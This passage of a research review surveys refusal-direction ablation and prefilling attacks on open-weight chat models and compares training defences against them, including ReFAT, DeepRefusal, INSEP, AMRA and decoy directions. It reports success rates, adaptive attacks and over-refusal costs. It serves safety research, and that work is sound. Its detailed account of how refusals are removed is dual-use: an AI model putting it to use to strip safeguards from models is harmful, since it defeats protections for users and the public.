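All twelve models had a direction whose removal ended most refusals, but the best place to find it depended on the pretraining run. Models from the first run complied much more often after ablation when the direction came from a better place than the fixed one. Testing only the fixed place might therefore have wrongly suggested that these models were partly resistant to single-direction ablation.

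Arditi and colleagues' method normally rejects directions whose ablation changes the model's responses to harmless prompts too much. Chang and colleagues dropped this condition for five of the twelve models, including all four from the first run. Refusal may be more entangled with other behaviour in those models, and the table doesn't show whether they still worked well after ablation. The table also counts replies that did not refuse, which is a weaker standard than counting replies that gave harmful help.

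Ablation had a uniform effect even though the models differed considerably in other respects. The researchers sampled 20 replies to each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusals. After correction for sampling noise, these rates had a correlation of 0.985 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.814 for two models from different runs. In a larger set of models built from 25 different collections of pretraining text, changing the text as well as the run lowered the average correlation only from 0.811 to 0.779. Chance events in pretraining therefore influence which jailbreaks work on a model, but they did not make refusal survive the loss of one direction in any of the twelve models tested.

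The result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. It could still be an artefact of the data, since all twelve models learned to refuse from the same examples. The researchers found the same differences between pretraining runs when they replaced those examples with other public safety data, but they tested this with jailbreaks, not ablation.

The 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied came from several developers and presumably learned from different examples. But the models tended to refuse in the same few stock phrases, so the results don't settle the question either.

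### Artefact of the data or general tendency

Gradient training would favour a shared direction even with less repetitive data, because the parts that gradients have in common add up faster than the parts that differ. Suppose that each of 100 harmful prompts produces a gradient with a shared part and a private part, each of length one, and that the private parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. Half of each gradient's squared length is then private. When training adds up the 100 gradients, the shared parts combine to a length of 100, but the private parts combine to a length of only √100, or 10.

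The shared part also accounts for about 99% of the improvement in each prompt's loss. For a small step, that improvement is proportional to the dot product of the prompt's own gradient with the sum, to which the shared part contributes 100 and the prompt's private part contributes 1. Once the change along the shared direction is enough to make the model refuse, the errors and gradients shrink, and the private parts get little further training. Real gradients don't divide this neatly, and common optimisers rescale them before each step. But the argument requires only some overlap between the gradients of different prompts, and the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that the gradients of harmful prompts overlap more than their wording alone would explain.

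The same process lets a model refuse harmful requests it never saw in training, since a new request only has to activate the shared direction. It can also lead to over-refusal. Chen and colleagues estimated how a training step on harmful prompts would affect harmless requests that look dangerous. Between 70% and 84% of these requests, depending on the model and the stage of training, met a condition that guarantees a small enough step will shift the model towards refusing them.

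Labunets mentions a related result by Papyan, Han and Donoho, who showed in 2020 that late in a classifier's training, the activations for each class tend to collapse towards that class's average. With two classes, this leaves two points separated by a single direction. Although a chat model is not trained to classify requests, choosing its first token is close to a two-way classification if all refusals open with "I" and most answers do not. If refusals instead had 16 openings, depending on the type of request, there would be 17 classes including answers, and separating them could take up to 16 directions.

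On this view, gradient training tends to compress refusal to about as many directions as its targets require, and today's repetitive refusals require very few. The evidence for this tendency is reasonably good; the refusal direction appeared in all twelve of Chang and colleagues' models, and the gradients for harmful prompts stayed unusually concentrated after Chen and colleagues matched the wording. The evidence that developers can overcome the tendency by changing the data is weaker and rests mainly on five small fine-tuning runs with 40 questions each.

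Two uncertainties could change this judgement. The first, as Chang and colleagues point out, is whether the refusal direction already exists in some form before post-training. If it comes largely from pretraining, where a model may learn to represent harm in general, varying the refusals would leave the main signal as concentrated as before. The second is scale. None of the three studies ran the decisive experiment, which would train several base models, each on a full set of refusals whose wording depends on the request, and then measure how many directions an edit must remove.

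## Training experiments meant to spread or harden refusal

Several groups have changed safety training so that refusal survives ablation. Most measured how often the trained model still refuses after ablation, but few checked how many directions refusal occupied after training. The refusal rate can't substitute for that count, because a model whose refusal is as low-dimensional as before may still refuse if the ablated direction was a poor estimate or if the decision has moved to another part of the network.

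### Safety training and the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued in 2025 that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they based this on KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and found that safety fine-tuning aligns early tokens much more than later ones. A model trained this way usually refuses at once or not at all. If something gets it past the opening, it has had little training in refusing from there.

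People who run an open-weight model can exploit this by prefilling, which means writing the first words of a compliant reply themselves and letting the model continue. In Xie and colleagues' tests, prefilling succeeded on 86.8% of harmful prompts with Llama-3 8B and 17.5% with Gemma 7B. Qi and colleagues counter this by training models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into a refusal. When Xie and colleagues trained the two models this way, prefilling succeeded on 3.0% of prompts with Llama-3 8B and 0.2% with Gemma 7B.

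The same training did little against ablation. Ablating the refusal direction still succeeded on 77.7% of prompts in Llama-3 8B, compared with 92.5% in the original model, and on 77.4% in Gemma, compared with 78.9%. This makes sense if refusals late in a reply depend on the same direction as refusals at the start, because ablation acts on every token. A model can therefore have deep refusal, meaning it can refuse at any point in a reply, without having high-dimensional refusal.

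### Refusals that explain first

Changing the wording of refusals had a larger effect. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that refusal is easy to isolate because standard refusals are short and formulaic. They had GPT-4o write longer ones for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each gives a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a short ethical reason. For example, the refusal for a question about spoofing email addresses describes what spoofing is before declining to help. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers, then abliterated both the original and the fine-tuned models.

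| Model | Original: refusals after abliteration | Extended refusals: refusals after abliteration | Extended refusals: coherent replies after abliteration | Extended refusals: MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6, 54.4 |

Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 78 to 80 percentage points and the fine-tuned models' rates by 3 to 9, from 100%. A second judge gave similar figures, although it put the smallest model's refusal rate at 89.3%, below the 90% the researchers claim for all three.

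The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so it probably counted incoherent but harmless replies as refusals. Incoherence can't explain the result, however, because only 10.9% of Llama 2's replies were incoherent. Even if all of them counted as refusals, about 82% of replies would still be coherent refusals, assuming the researchers measured both scores on the same replies.

Extra training probably doesn't explain all of the effect either, but the study didn't control for it. It compared its models with the original releases, rather than with copies fine-tuned on the same prompts with short refusals. Xie and colleagues ran a similar control for their own method and found that ordinary refusal training reduced the success of ablation in Llama 2 7B only from 90.4% to 73.3%. More importantly, the study without this control doesn't report over-refusal.

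#### Has refusal become entangled with other abilities?

The original models remained fully coherent after abliteration, but none of the fine-tuned models did. Two of the fine-tuned models also lost about five points on MMLU. The smallest one's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 26.7 to 49.5. Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that refusal has become more intertwined with the models' general functioning. If they are right, refusal in these models overlaps with useful features, as a developer would want.

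However, these edits did not remove refusal, so we can't tell from them how much damage removing it would do. The researchers chose the direction whose ablation reduced refusals most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. If no better direction were available, this rule could select one that matters for general ability and only slightly for refusal. In Qwen2.5 3B, the edit removed few refusals and did almost no damage, which suggests that it missed the refusal mechanism.

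Comparing all the candidate directions gives better support for entanglement. Directions that reduced refusals more also tended to reduce MMLU scores and raise perplexity. But all the candidates were differences in means, and we saw earlier that using a more carefully estimated direction can remove refusal with much less damage.

These candidates might also be poor because the researchers computed them from activations on the prompt. A standard chat model's first word begins either a refusal or an answer, so the activations at the end of the prompt must determine which. A model trained on extended refusals starts with a neutral overview, so its activations need not determine whether it will refuse until it has written a paragraph. The difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts would then be a weaker indicator of whether the model will refuse. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*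 describes the method as spreading the refusal signal across tokens, which fits the evidence better than the original claim that it spreads the signal across dimensions.

The claim about dimensions rests on the distance Abu Shairah and colleagues measured between the average harmful and harmless activations at the end of the network. Abliteration reduced this distance from 76.3 to 47.5 in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B, but only from 75.0 to 65.0 in the fine-tuned version. But two averages always differ by a single vector, so the distance between them can't show how many dimensions refusal occupies.

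The figures can instead reflect how closely the ablated direction, r̂, matched the final difference. If abliteration only deleted the component along r̂, the distance would shrink by a factor of √(1 − c²), where c is the cosine similarity between r̂ and the final difference. Based on the measurements, c would then be about 0.78 in the original model and 0.50 in the fine-tuned one. A single direction poorly matched to r̂ would produce the second value just as well as a spread over many directions. This calculation is only a rough guide because it ignores how later layers respond to the edit.

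### Training while the direction is missing

Another approach is to remove the refusal direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, developed this method, ReFAT, mainly as a defence against jailbreak prompts. Adversarial training normally searches for attacks that beat the current model and then trains the model to withstand them:

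maximise over parameters [ minimise over perturbations δ [ preference for refusing, given activations H + δ ] ]

The inner search takes a lot of compute. Yu and colleagues wanted to replace it with ablation of the refusal direction, because four kinds of jailbreak all shifted activations roughly opposite to that direction. When the researchers reset the component along the refusal direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working.

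They also report that the refusal direction approximates the worst possible perturbation, but the evidence is weak because they compared it with 99 random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with any given direction, so a useful direction should easily beat 99 random ones. Gradient descent might still find a much worse perturbation.

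ReFAT ablates the refusal direction on a random share p of the harmful training prompts. Its loss has three parts:

loss = − p × log P(refusal | harmful prompt, direction ablated)
 − (1 − p) × log P(refusal | harmful prompt)
 − log P(helpful answer | harmless prompt)

Activations change as the model trains, so every few steps the method re-estimates the direction from fresh samples of harmful and harmless prompts. After training, the model runs without ablation.

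The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered when Yu and colleagues ablated its refusal direction. The "refusal training" column is a control trained on the same data without ablation. Embedding-space adversarial training perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Embedding-space adversarial training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
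| Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | 18.8% |

The ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B answered 7.6% of the same requests without an attack, so ablation added less than three points. The training lowered its MMLU score by 0.7 points and did not increase refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous. The control makes this stronger evidence than the study of extended refusals, particularly for Llama. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training accounted for well over half of the improvement.

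ReFAT still failed on some jailbreak prompts that led the model to respond in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues attribute this to computing the refusal direction from English instructions, and suggest using a more varied set.

The ReFAT study mainly measured behaviour. It examined the geometry of jailbreaks before training, but did not count the directions that controlled refusal afterwards. The best clue to what changed comes from sample replies. With the refusal direction ablated, the original Llama opened cheerfully ("A sneaky question!") and then explained identity theft. The ReFAT version opened in a similar tone but then said that unfortunately it couldn't help. So ablation still affected the opening of the reply, but the model went on to refuse a few words later.

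### Rebuilding refusal without adding dimensions

A model that learns to refuse without its old refusal direction can still have one-dimensional refusal. Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, its refusal signal and other evidence of harm, such as the subject of the request. Harmful prompts lie at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). The original model refuses if the first feature exceeds 0.5, so ablating the direction (1, 0) ends refusal.

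Training with that direction ablated places harmful prompts at (0, 1), where only the second feature distinguishes them from harmless ones. The model might learn to add the two features and refuse if the sum exceeds 0.5. A harmful prompt then scores 2 normally and 1 after either feature is ablated, so the model still refuses in both cases. But the sum is a linear readout, so ablating (0.71, 0.71) moves the prompt from (1, 1) to (0, 0) and ends refusal with a rank-one edit. That direction is also the new difference in means, so an attacker who recomputes the difference from the trained model will find it.

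The model could instead rebuild refusal in a later layer. Suppose an early layer writes a refusal signal along r, and training causes a later layer to process the subject of the request again and write a second refusal signal along a new direction q. Ablating r leaves q in place. A researcher who looked at any one layer would still find a single controlling direction, r in the early layers and q in the late ones. To end refusal, an attacker would have to ablate both directions or erase the evidence about the subject that both refusal signals depend on. This is the case from the start of the report in which redundant parts share one upstream signal.

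A model can also rebuild refusal from one token to the next. Each new token depends on the reply so far, so training can teach the model to refuse even after it has begun a cheerful answer about identity theft. The sample replies from ReFAT look like this kind of recovery.

ReFAT re-estimates the direction during training, which should in principle prevent the simplest of these outcomes. Once the model relied on the sum of the two features, the training procedure would start to ablate (0.71, 0.71) as well. The model would then have to use evidence that the difference in means does not capture, or recompute the verdict where the ablation does not reach. Yu and colleagues' results don't show which of these happened.

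#### DeepRefusal and the choice of direction

Xie and colleagues' own method, DeepRefusal, also trains the model under ablation but estimates the direction once, from the original model, and keeps it fixed. During training it ablates that direction at random layers and random tokens:

h' = h − Q × M × r̂(r̂ᵀh)

Q is drawn once for each layer, and M once for each token in that layer. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the model's refusal signal disappears in a different pattern each time. The training data also includes harmful openings followed by refusals, as in Qi and colleagues' method.

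Xie and colleagues tested the result with two directions, one from the original model and one re-estimated from the trained model. They report both tests for three models.

| Model | Original model, its own direction ablated | DeepRefusal, original model's direction ablated | DeepRefusal, new direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
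| Llama 2 7B | 90.4% | 0.0% | 36.9% |

After training, Llama 2 kept refusing when the direction removed during training was removed again, but removing a new direction still stopped refusal on more than a third of the prompts. The two-feature example produces the same pattern. In the other two models, neither removal worked, which is much stronger evidence of resistance, although it doesn't show where the resistance comes from.

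A low success rate when ablating a newly estimated direction can also mean that the defence has made the estimate inaccurate. Xie and colleagues report results for Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that suppresses harmful activations. Ablating a direction estimated from the defended model succeeded on only 1.2% of prompts, but ablating the original model's direction succeeded on 48.0%. The defended model still had a direction whose removal often stopped it refusing, and the usual procedure failed to find it. With DeepRefusal, ablating either direction had a low success rate on Llama-3 and Gemma, which rules out this particular explanation for those models, but other directions might exist.

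The choice of direction during training also mattered. Xie and colleagues had found that re-estimating the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues did, gave unstable directions. When they trained Llama-3 8B this way, ablation still succeeded on 75.8% of prompts, which appears to contradict the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues report for the same base model. But prefilling also succeeded on 76.2% of prompts, whereas training on harmful openings without any ablation had reduced that figure to 3.0%. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, so it is weak evidence about ReFAT itself.

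#### The price in over-refusal

DeepRefusal has a clearer drawback than ReFAT. Xie and colleagues varied the ablation probability p in Llama-3 8B and measured refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

| p | Success of ablation after training | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
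| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears suddenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. One reason may be that the method ablates the signal at a given layer and token only when Q and M are both 1, which happens with probability p². That is 9% of the time at p = 0.3, compared with 25% at p = 0.5. At the lower rate, enough of the signal probably gets through elsewhere that the model has little need to learn another way of refusing. The researchers chose p = 0.5, which scored 0.2% in their main comparison and 3.3% here, so repeated runs may differ by a few points.

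Over-refusal rose as training removed the refusal direction more often. Presumably this direction is the model's best summary of whether a request is harmful, and without it the model must rely on less reliable cues, such as subject matter, which harmless requests share. DeepRefusal left Llama-3 8B's MMLU score almost unchanged but reduced its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.89 to 5.94. Refusal training without ablation accounted for about two thirds of that loss.

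Xie and colleagues describe the trained models as having a deeper and more robust refusal mechanism. Their main experiments measure attack success, capability and over-refusal, so their description of the mechanism is an inference.

### Training against perturbed activations

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured the geometry of refusal after latent adversarial training. This method perturbs the residual stream, within a size limit, in whatever way most increases the model's loss, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The researchers expected it to disperse refusal, so that a single vector would describe it less well. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B Chat: the original, one with latent adversarial training, and one trained with perturbations of the token embeddings instead.

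For each version, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and computed how much of the variance in these differences lay along each successive perpendicular component. They then ablated each version's own refusal direction and tested the ablated version on 520 harmful requests.

| Version | First component | Second component | Implied stable rank | Refusals after ablation |
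|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 2.3 | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 1.9 | 16.9% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated refusal. The first two components held about 74% of the variance, compared with about 54% in the original model. The values in the stable rank column are not from the paper. They are 1 divided by the first component's share, which equals the stable rank if the percentages refer to squared singular values.

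The versions with higher stable ranks refused more often after ablation, as Labunets's hypothesis predicts. But the comparison covers only one training run per method on one base model, and the stable ranks are close together. The original and latent-trained versions also refused at similar rates, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals (16.9% to 23.9% and 13.7% to 20.1%), so the evidence that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable is weak. The improvement from embedding-space training is well outside the margin of error.

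In a forum summary of the same work, the researchers contradict both points, saying that latent adversarial training encodes refusal in a more distributed way and produced the most robust of the three models. The paper's measurements don't support this for the case where each model loses its own direction. The confusion may come partly from a different comparison. When the researchers ablated the same vector in all three models, the latent-trained model kept the most refusals. But the vector taken from that model was the most effective against all three, so it kept the fewest refusals when each model's own vector was ablated.

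The second component grew from about 5% to 20% of the variance, so refusal could be described as more two-dimensional than before, even though the first component grew as well. Some of this variance must come from the subjects of the instructions, because the instructions in each pair were unrelated (one pair contrasts exploiting software with staying healthy). Ablating only one direction still left fewer refusals than in the original model, so the second component, whatever it represents, did not serve as a backup.

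#### Why perturbation training might concentrate refusal

Abbas and colleagues suggest that the perturbations lead the model to explore more of its activation space and learn a more complete refusal feature. A simpler explanation is that withstanding a bounded perturbation and withstanding ablation require different things. Suppose a model refuses when a score along one direction exceeds 1, and harmful prompts score 3. A perturbation that can lower the score by at most 4 can bring it to −1, so the model complies. Training can fix this by doubling the prompts' score to 6, because the same perturbation then lowers it only to 2 and the model still refuses.

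Ablating a direction sets the score along it to zero, whether the score started at 3 or at 6. Lengthening the signal along one direction therefore defends well against limited perturbations but does nothing against ablation. It would also make the direction easier to estimate, because the signal would stand out more from the variation among prompts. Training under ablation doesn't reward lengthening the removed signal, so the model has to learn another one.

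Results from the other two groups are broadly consistent with this. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 8B, a version of latent adversarial training reduced the success of ablation only from 53.3% to 45.0%. Xie and colleagues found almost no change in the same base model, from 92.5% to 91.0%. Embedding-space training helped somewhat more, as it did for Abbas and colleagues. It also uses bounded perturbations, so the explanation doesn't account for the difference between the two methods.

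### Refusal that moves instead of spreading

Adversarial training can also use prompts. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) keeps a pool of harmful requests, automatically searches for text to add to them that overcomes the current model's refusal, and trains the model to refuse the modified requests. Lan, Li and colleagues studied how R2D2 affects the directions and small subspaces that control refusal (*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, 2026). They count a direction or subspace only if changing it affects refusal without greatly altering the model's responses to safe prompts.

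*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* compares R2D2 with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, using geometric measurements and interventions. R2D2 reduced the success of a fixed source of HarmBench attacks to zero early in training, but refusal did not expand into more dimensions. According to the summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, the refusal representation stayed low-dimensional and moved to an earlier layer.

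A model can become much harder to jailbreak with prompts while its refusal stays compact enough for an attacker to remove. Yu and colleagues' results for R2D2 are consistent with this. In Llama-3 8B, R2D2 reduced the success rate of ablation only from 53.3% to 43.9%. In Mistral 7B, it reduced the rate from 85.6% to 44.6%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests that look dangerous (80.0%, down from 92.4%).

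Refusal can also move during fine-tuning unrelated to attacks. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can shift both the layer and the token position at which the standard search finds the refusal direction. The researchers tried to restore safety in a version of Llama 2 7B Chat fine-tuned on medical data by adding refusal directions back to it. After comparing several combinations, they chose the original model's direction, applied at the fine-tuned model's new layer, so the original direction apparently still worked even though the layer had changed.

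If training moves the refusal direction to a new location, a model can look resistant when a test ablates only a direction taken from the old one. Using a fixed location similarly made some of Chang and colleagues' models look partly resistant. Researchers testing trained defences therefore need to search for the direction again in each defended model, and the circuit breaker result suggests they should also try the original model's direction.

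## Defences tested against several removal methods

Ablation can fail because refusal no longer depends on a few directions. It can also fail because the attacker has estimated the wrong direction, as happened with circuit breakers in Xie and colleagues' tests. Hiding the direction protects a model only until someone finds a better way to estimate it, whereas spreading refusal over many directions would force every attacker to make a larger edit. Several defences published in 2026 are designed to hide the direction.

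### INSEP and the separability ratio

Brugere and colleagues designed INSEP to leave the difference in means with almost nothing to find. For each prompt, let p be the component of its activation along r̂. Their measure of separability is

d = (average p on harmful prompts − average p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

If the averages are 3 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, then d = 4. Halving every activation would halve the gap and quarter the variances, leaving d at 4, so the model can't lower d by shrinking its activations. It has to bring the averages closer together or spread the prompts more widely along r̂. With a gap of 0.5 and variances of 1, d falls to 0.125.

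Each training step selects the prompts in a batch that are easiest to separate, then adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce d on them. The method recomputes r̂ at every step, as an attacker would after each change to the model.

A model could reach a low d by treating all prompts alike, which would also end refusal. Three behavioural terms in the loss prevent this. They train the model to reproduce the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, reproduce its answers to harmless ones, and refuse even after a reply has opened with words of agreement. Brugere and colleagues leave out prompts that the original model handled wrongly, so training doesn't copy those mistakes.

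Much of the method's resistance to weight edits comes from its separability part. When the researchers dropped it from the loss and chose prompts at random in Qwen2.5-7B, harm after ordinary ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What INSEP changed inside the model

Brugere and colleagues also directly measured how separable harmful and harmless prompts were in Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts they had not used to estimate the directions. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

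| Measurement | Original model | After INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the two averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the difference in means | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along a whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after ablating the difference in means | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after ablating the whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

A whitened direction gives less weight to gaps between the averages along axes where the activations vary more. Suppose the averages differ by 0.09 along one axis, where the standard deviation is 1.33, and by 0.05 along another, where it is only 0.01. The difference in means, (0.09, 0.05), points mostly along the first axis and barely separates the prompts. The whitened direction points almost entirely along the second axis, where the gap is five standard deviations.

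INSEP therefore removed the separation between harmful and harmless prompts along the axis that ablation normally estimates, but a linear classifier could still tell them apart. Ablating the direction that separated them better didn't end refusal either. Brugere and colleagues conclude that this direction tracks the content of prompts, since it already separated the two groups at the first layer of the original model, before any processing related to refusal.

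INSEP also made the estimated direction less stable. Directions estimated from separate sets of prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the original model, but only about 0.8 on average after INSEP. Removing a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a signal leaves 36% of the signal's squared length. The attack still failed when the researchers estimated the direction from prompts that INSEP had not trained on, with harm at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the original model.

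These measurements don't show that refusal has become higher-dimensional. Brugere and colleagues did not search for the smallest edit that ends refusal, fit a concept cone to the defended model or measure the stable rank of its refusal signal. They reasonably infer that refusal must depend on structure that ablating the estimated direction can't remove, but that structure could be a single direction that the available estimators miss. The best evidence for more than one direction is that an attack that removes several local directions at once produced an average harm of only 0.113 across eight models. However, that attack also relies on the activations of contrasting prompts, and on half of the models it did better against INSEP than any other attack in the study.

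### Aliases for the refusal signal

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides refusal behind a code. The method, AMRA, edits the matrices that write to the residual stream. Where a matrix W would write some amount along the refusal direction r, the edited version writes the same multiple of a random vector a, the alias. For one direction of length one, the edit is

W'x = Wx + (a − r)(rᵀWx)

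An output that contained 3r now contains 3a. The alias would not trigger refusal in later parts of the network, so Truong also corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream. They then respond to the coded activations approximately as they did to the original ones.

This changes where refusal is written without requiring it to use more dimensions. In Llama-3-8B, the version Truong selected replaced one direction in each edited matrix with one alias, and in Gemma 2 9B it replaced four.

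Truong tested the two models against ordinary ablation, using a score that is higher when a model is more inclined to refuse. After ablation, the score was 5.7 in the original Llama and 7.8 in the defended one, compared with about 10 in both before ablation. In Gemma, the defence raised the post-ablation score from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the score of about 7 before ablation. Truong also reports harmful outputs in at most 1% of tests for the defended models and at most 2% for the undefended ones. Because even the undefended rate is so low, these figures probably describe the models before ablation and don't measure how often an ablated model gives harmful help.

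The defence did little harm to Llama's performance, but it reduced the share of grade-school math problems Gemma solved from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong also warns that the method is useful only before a model's first release, since anyone with the original weights can edit those instead.

### Decoys and attackers who try again

An estimate of the refusal direction can also be wrong because a larger signal masks it. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) reassign a few neurons that contribute little to the model, so that they detect the refusal direction and add a large decoy signal perpendicular to it. Harmful prompts then differ from harmless ones mainly in the decoy signal, so the difference in means points towards the decoy.

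The researchers optimise the decoy directions against a simulated ablation attack and leave the rest of the model's weights unchanged. They also train the decoys to preserve refusals and ordinary answers. An early version could meet most of these objectives by cheerfully agreeing and then refusing mid-sentence, so they added a term that rewards refusing from the first token.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that strong decoys limit how much the ablated directions can overlap with refusal, but a small overlap doesn't always protect refusal. Suppose refusal adds 2 along one axis and the decoy adds 10 along another. The difference in means is (2, 10), whose cosine similarity with the refusal axis is about 0.2. Ablating this direction from an activation that contains only the refusal signal, (2, 0), leaves 96% of that signal, but ablating it from the full activation, (2, 10), leaves nothing. The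 decoy makes the full activation's projection onto the ablated direction so large that even a small overlap removes the whole refusal signal.

The decoys' nonlinearity therefore matters. Their strength grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal, so the ratio of decoy to refusal signal varies between prompts. If harmless prompts lie at zero and two harmful prompts produce activations of (1, 5) and (3, 45), with the refusal signal first and the decoy second, the difference in means is (2, 25). Ablating this direction reduces the first prompt's refusal signal from 1 to 0.6, but changes the second's from 3 to −0.6. To protect both prompts, the model would have to read the refusal signal somewhere the decoy is absent, or respond to the edit in a way this example leaves out. The overlap bound doesn't show whether it does either, so the evidence for the defence is mainly experimental.

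In Llama-3-8B, decoys reduced the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85% to 1.8%. The rate stayed below 10% across six model families. An automated search over weight edits succeeded on 18% of prompts, compared with 88.7% without the defence. Optimising one set of decoys took about two minutes on a single GPU.

Muhamed and colleagues then tested an adaptive attacker, who re-estimates the difference in means after each ablation and removes the new direction as well. This attack succeeded on 65% of prompts against the defended Llama. The original refusal mechanism was still present, and removing the decoys evidently exposed enough of it to disable refusal on most prompts. The defence's "effective rank" counts strong decoy signals, which indicates how many misleading directions an attacker may remove before reaching refusal. It does not measure how many directions refusal itself needs.

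The best trained defence in the same comparison did only slightly better, at 58%. A low success rate under one round of ablation is therefore poor evidence of high-dimensional refusal, even when the defence comes from training. But the adaptive edit removes more directions than ordinary ablation, so its success doesn't show that removing a single direction would have been enough.

*Bait-and-Recover* (2026) adds two components to a similar idea. One corrupts the activations at the point where an attacker would measure them, and the other restores the normal computation at the next layer. The lowest refusal rate that an automated search could reach, averaged across four Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, rose from 16.25% to 71.75%. The paper identifies network-wide direction estimates as the main remaining weakness and leaves more adaptive estimators for future work.

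### Seven defences under five attacks

Most defence studies test one kind of ablation on a few models. Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six published defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo-2-13B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-14B. The six published defences were ReFAT, AMRA, circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, Booster and ART. Booster is meant to resist harmful fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposed ART, which trains a model to refuse after ablation, much as ReFAT does.

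Four of the attacks edit weights: ordinary ablation, an affine edit like the one Marshall and colleagues proposed, removal of several local directions, and an automated search for the best edit. The fifth is prefilling. The researchers trained every defence with three random seeds and ran each of the first three attacks on every trained model with three samples of prompts. This gave 33 harm measurements for each combination of defence and base model, and reduced the effect that one lucky training run or one poor estimate could have on the result.

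The composite score is the product of safety, the lowest of three behaviour measures, and retained MMLU accuracy. The table averages results over the base models in two ways, using either the mean harm across attacks or the harm from the most harmful attack.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite, average harm | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
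| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| No defence | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP had the highest average composite score on every base model. Under the worst attack, it led on all but Mistral-7B, where circuit breakers scored slightly higher. INSEP protected Mistral-7B only partly, with harm between 0.23 and 0.37 under every attack. On Phi-4, it kept harm low, but the model refused 22% of harmless prompts.

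The harm scores for Qwen2.5-7B show why one attack isn't enough to rank defences:

| Defence | Ablation | Affine edit | Several directions | Automated search | Prefilling | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 100% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 98% |
| Booster | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 99% |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 87% |
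| No defence | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 99% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 99% |
| AMRA | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 54% |
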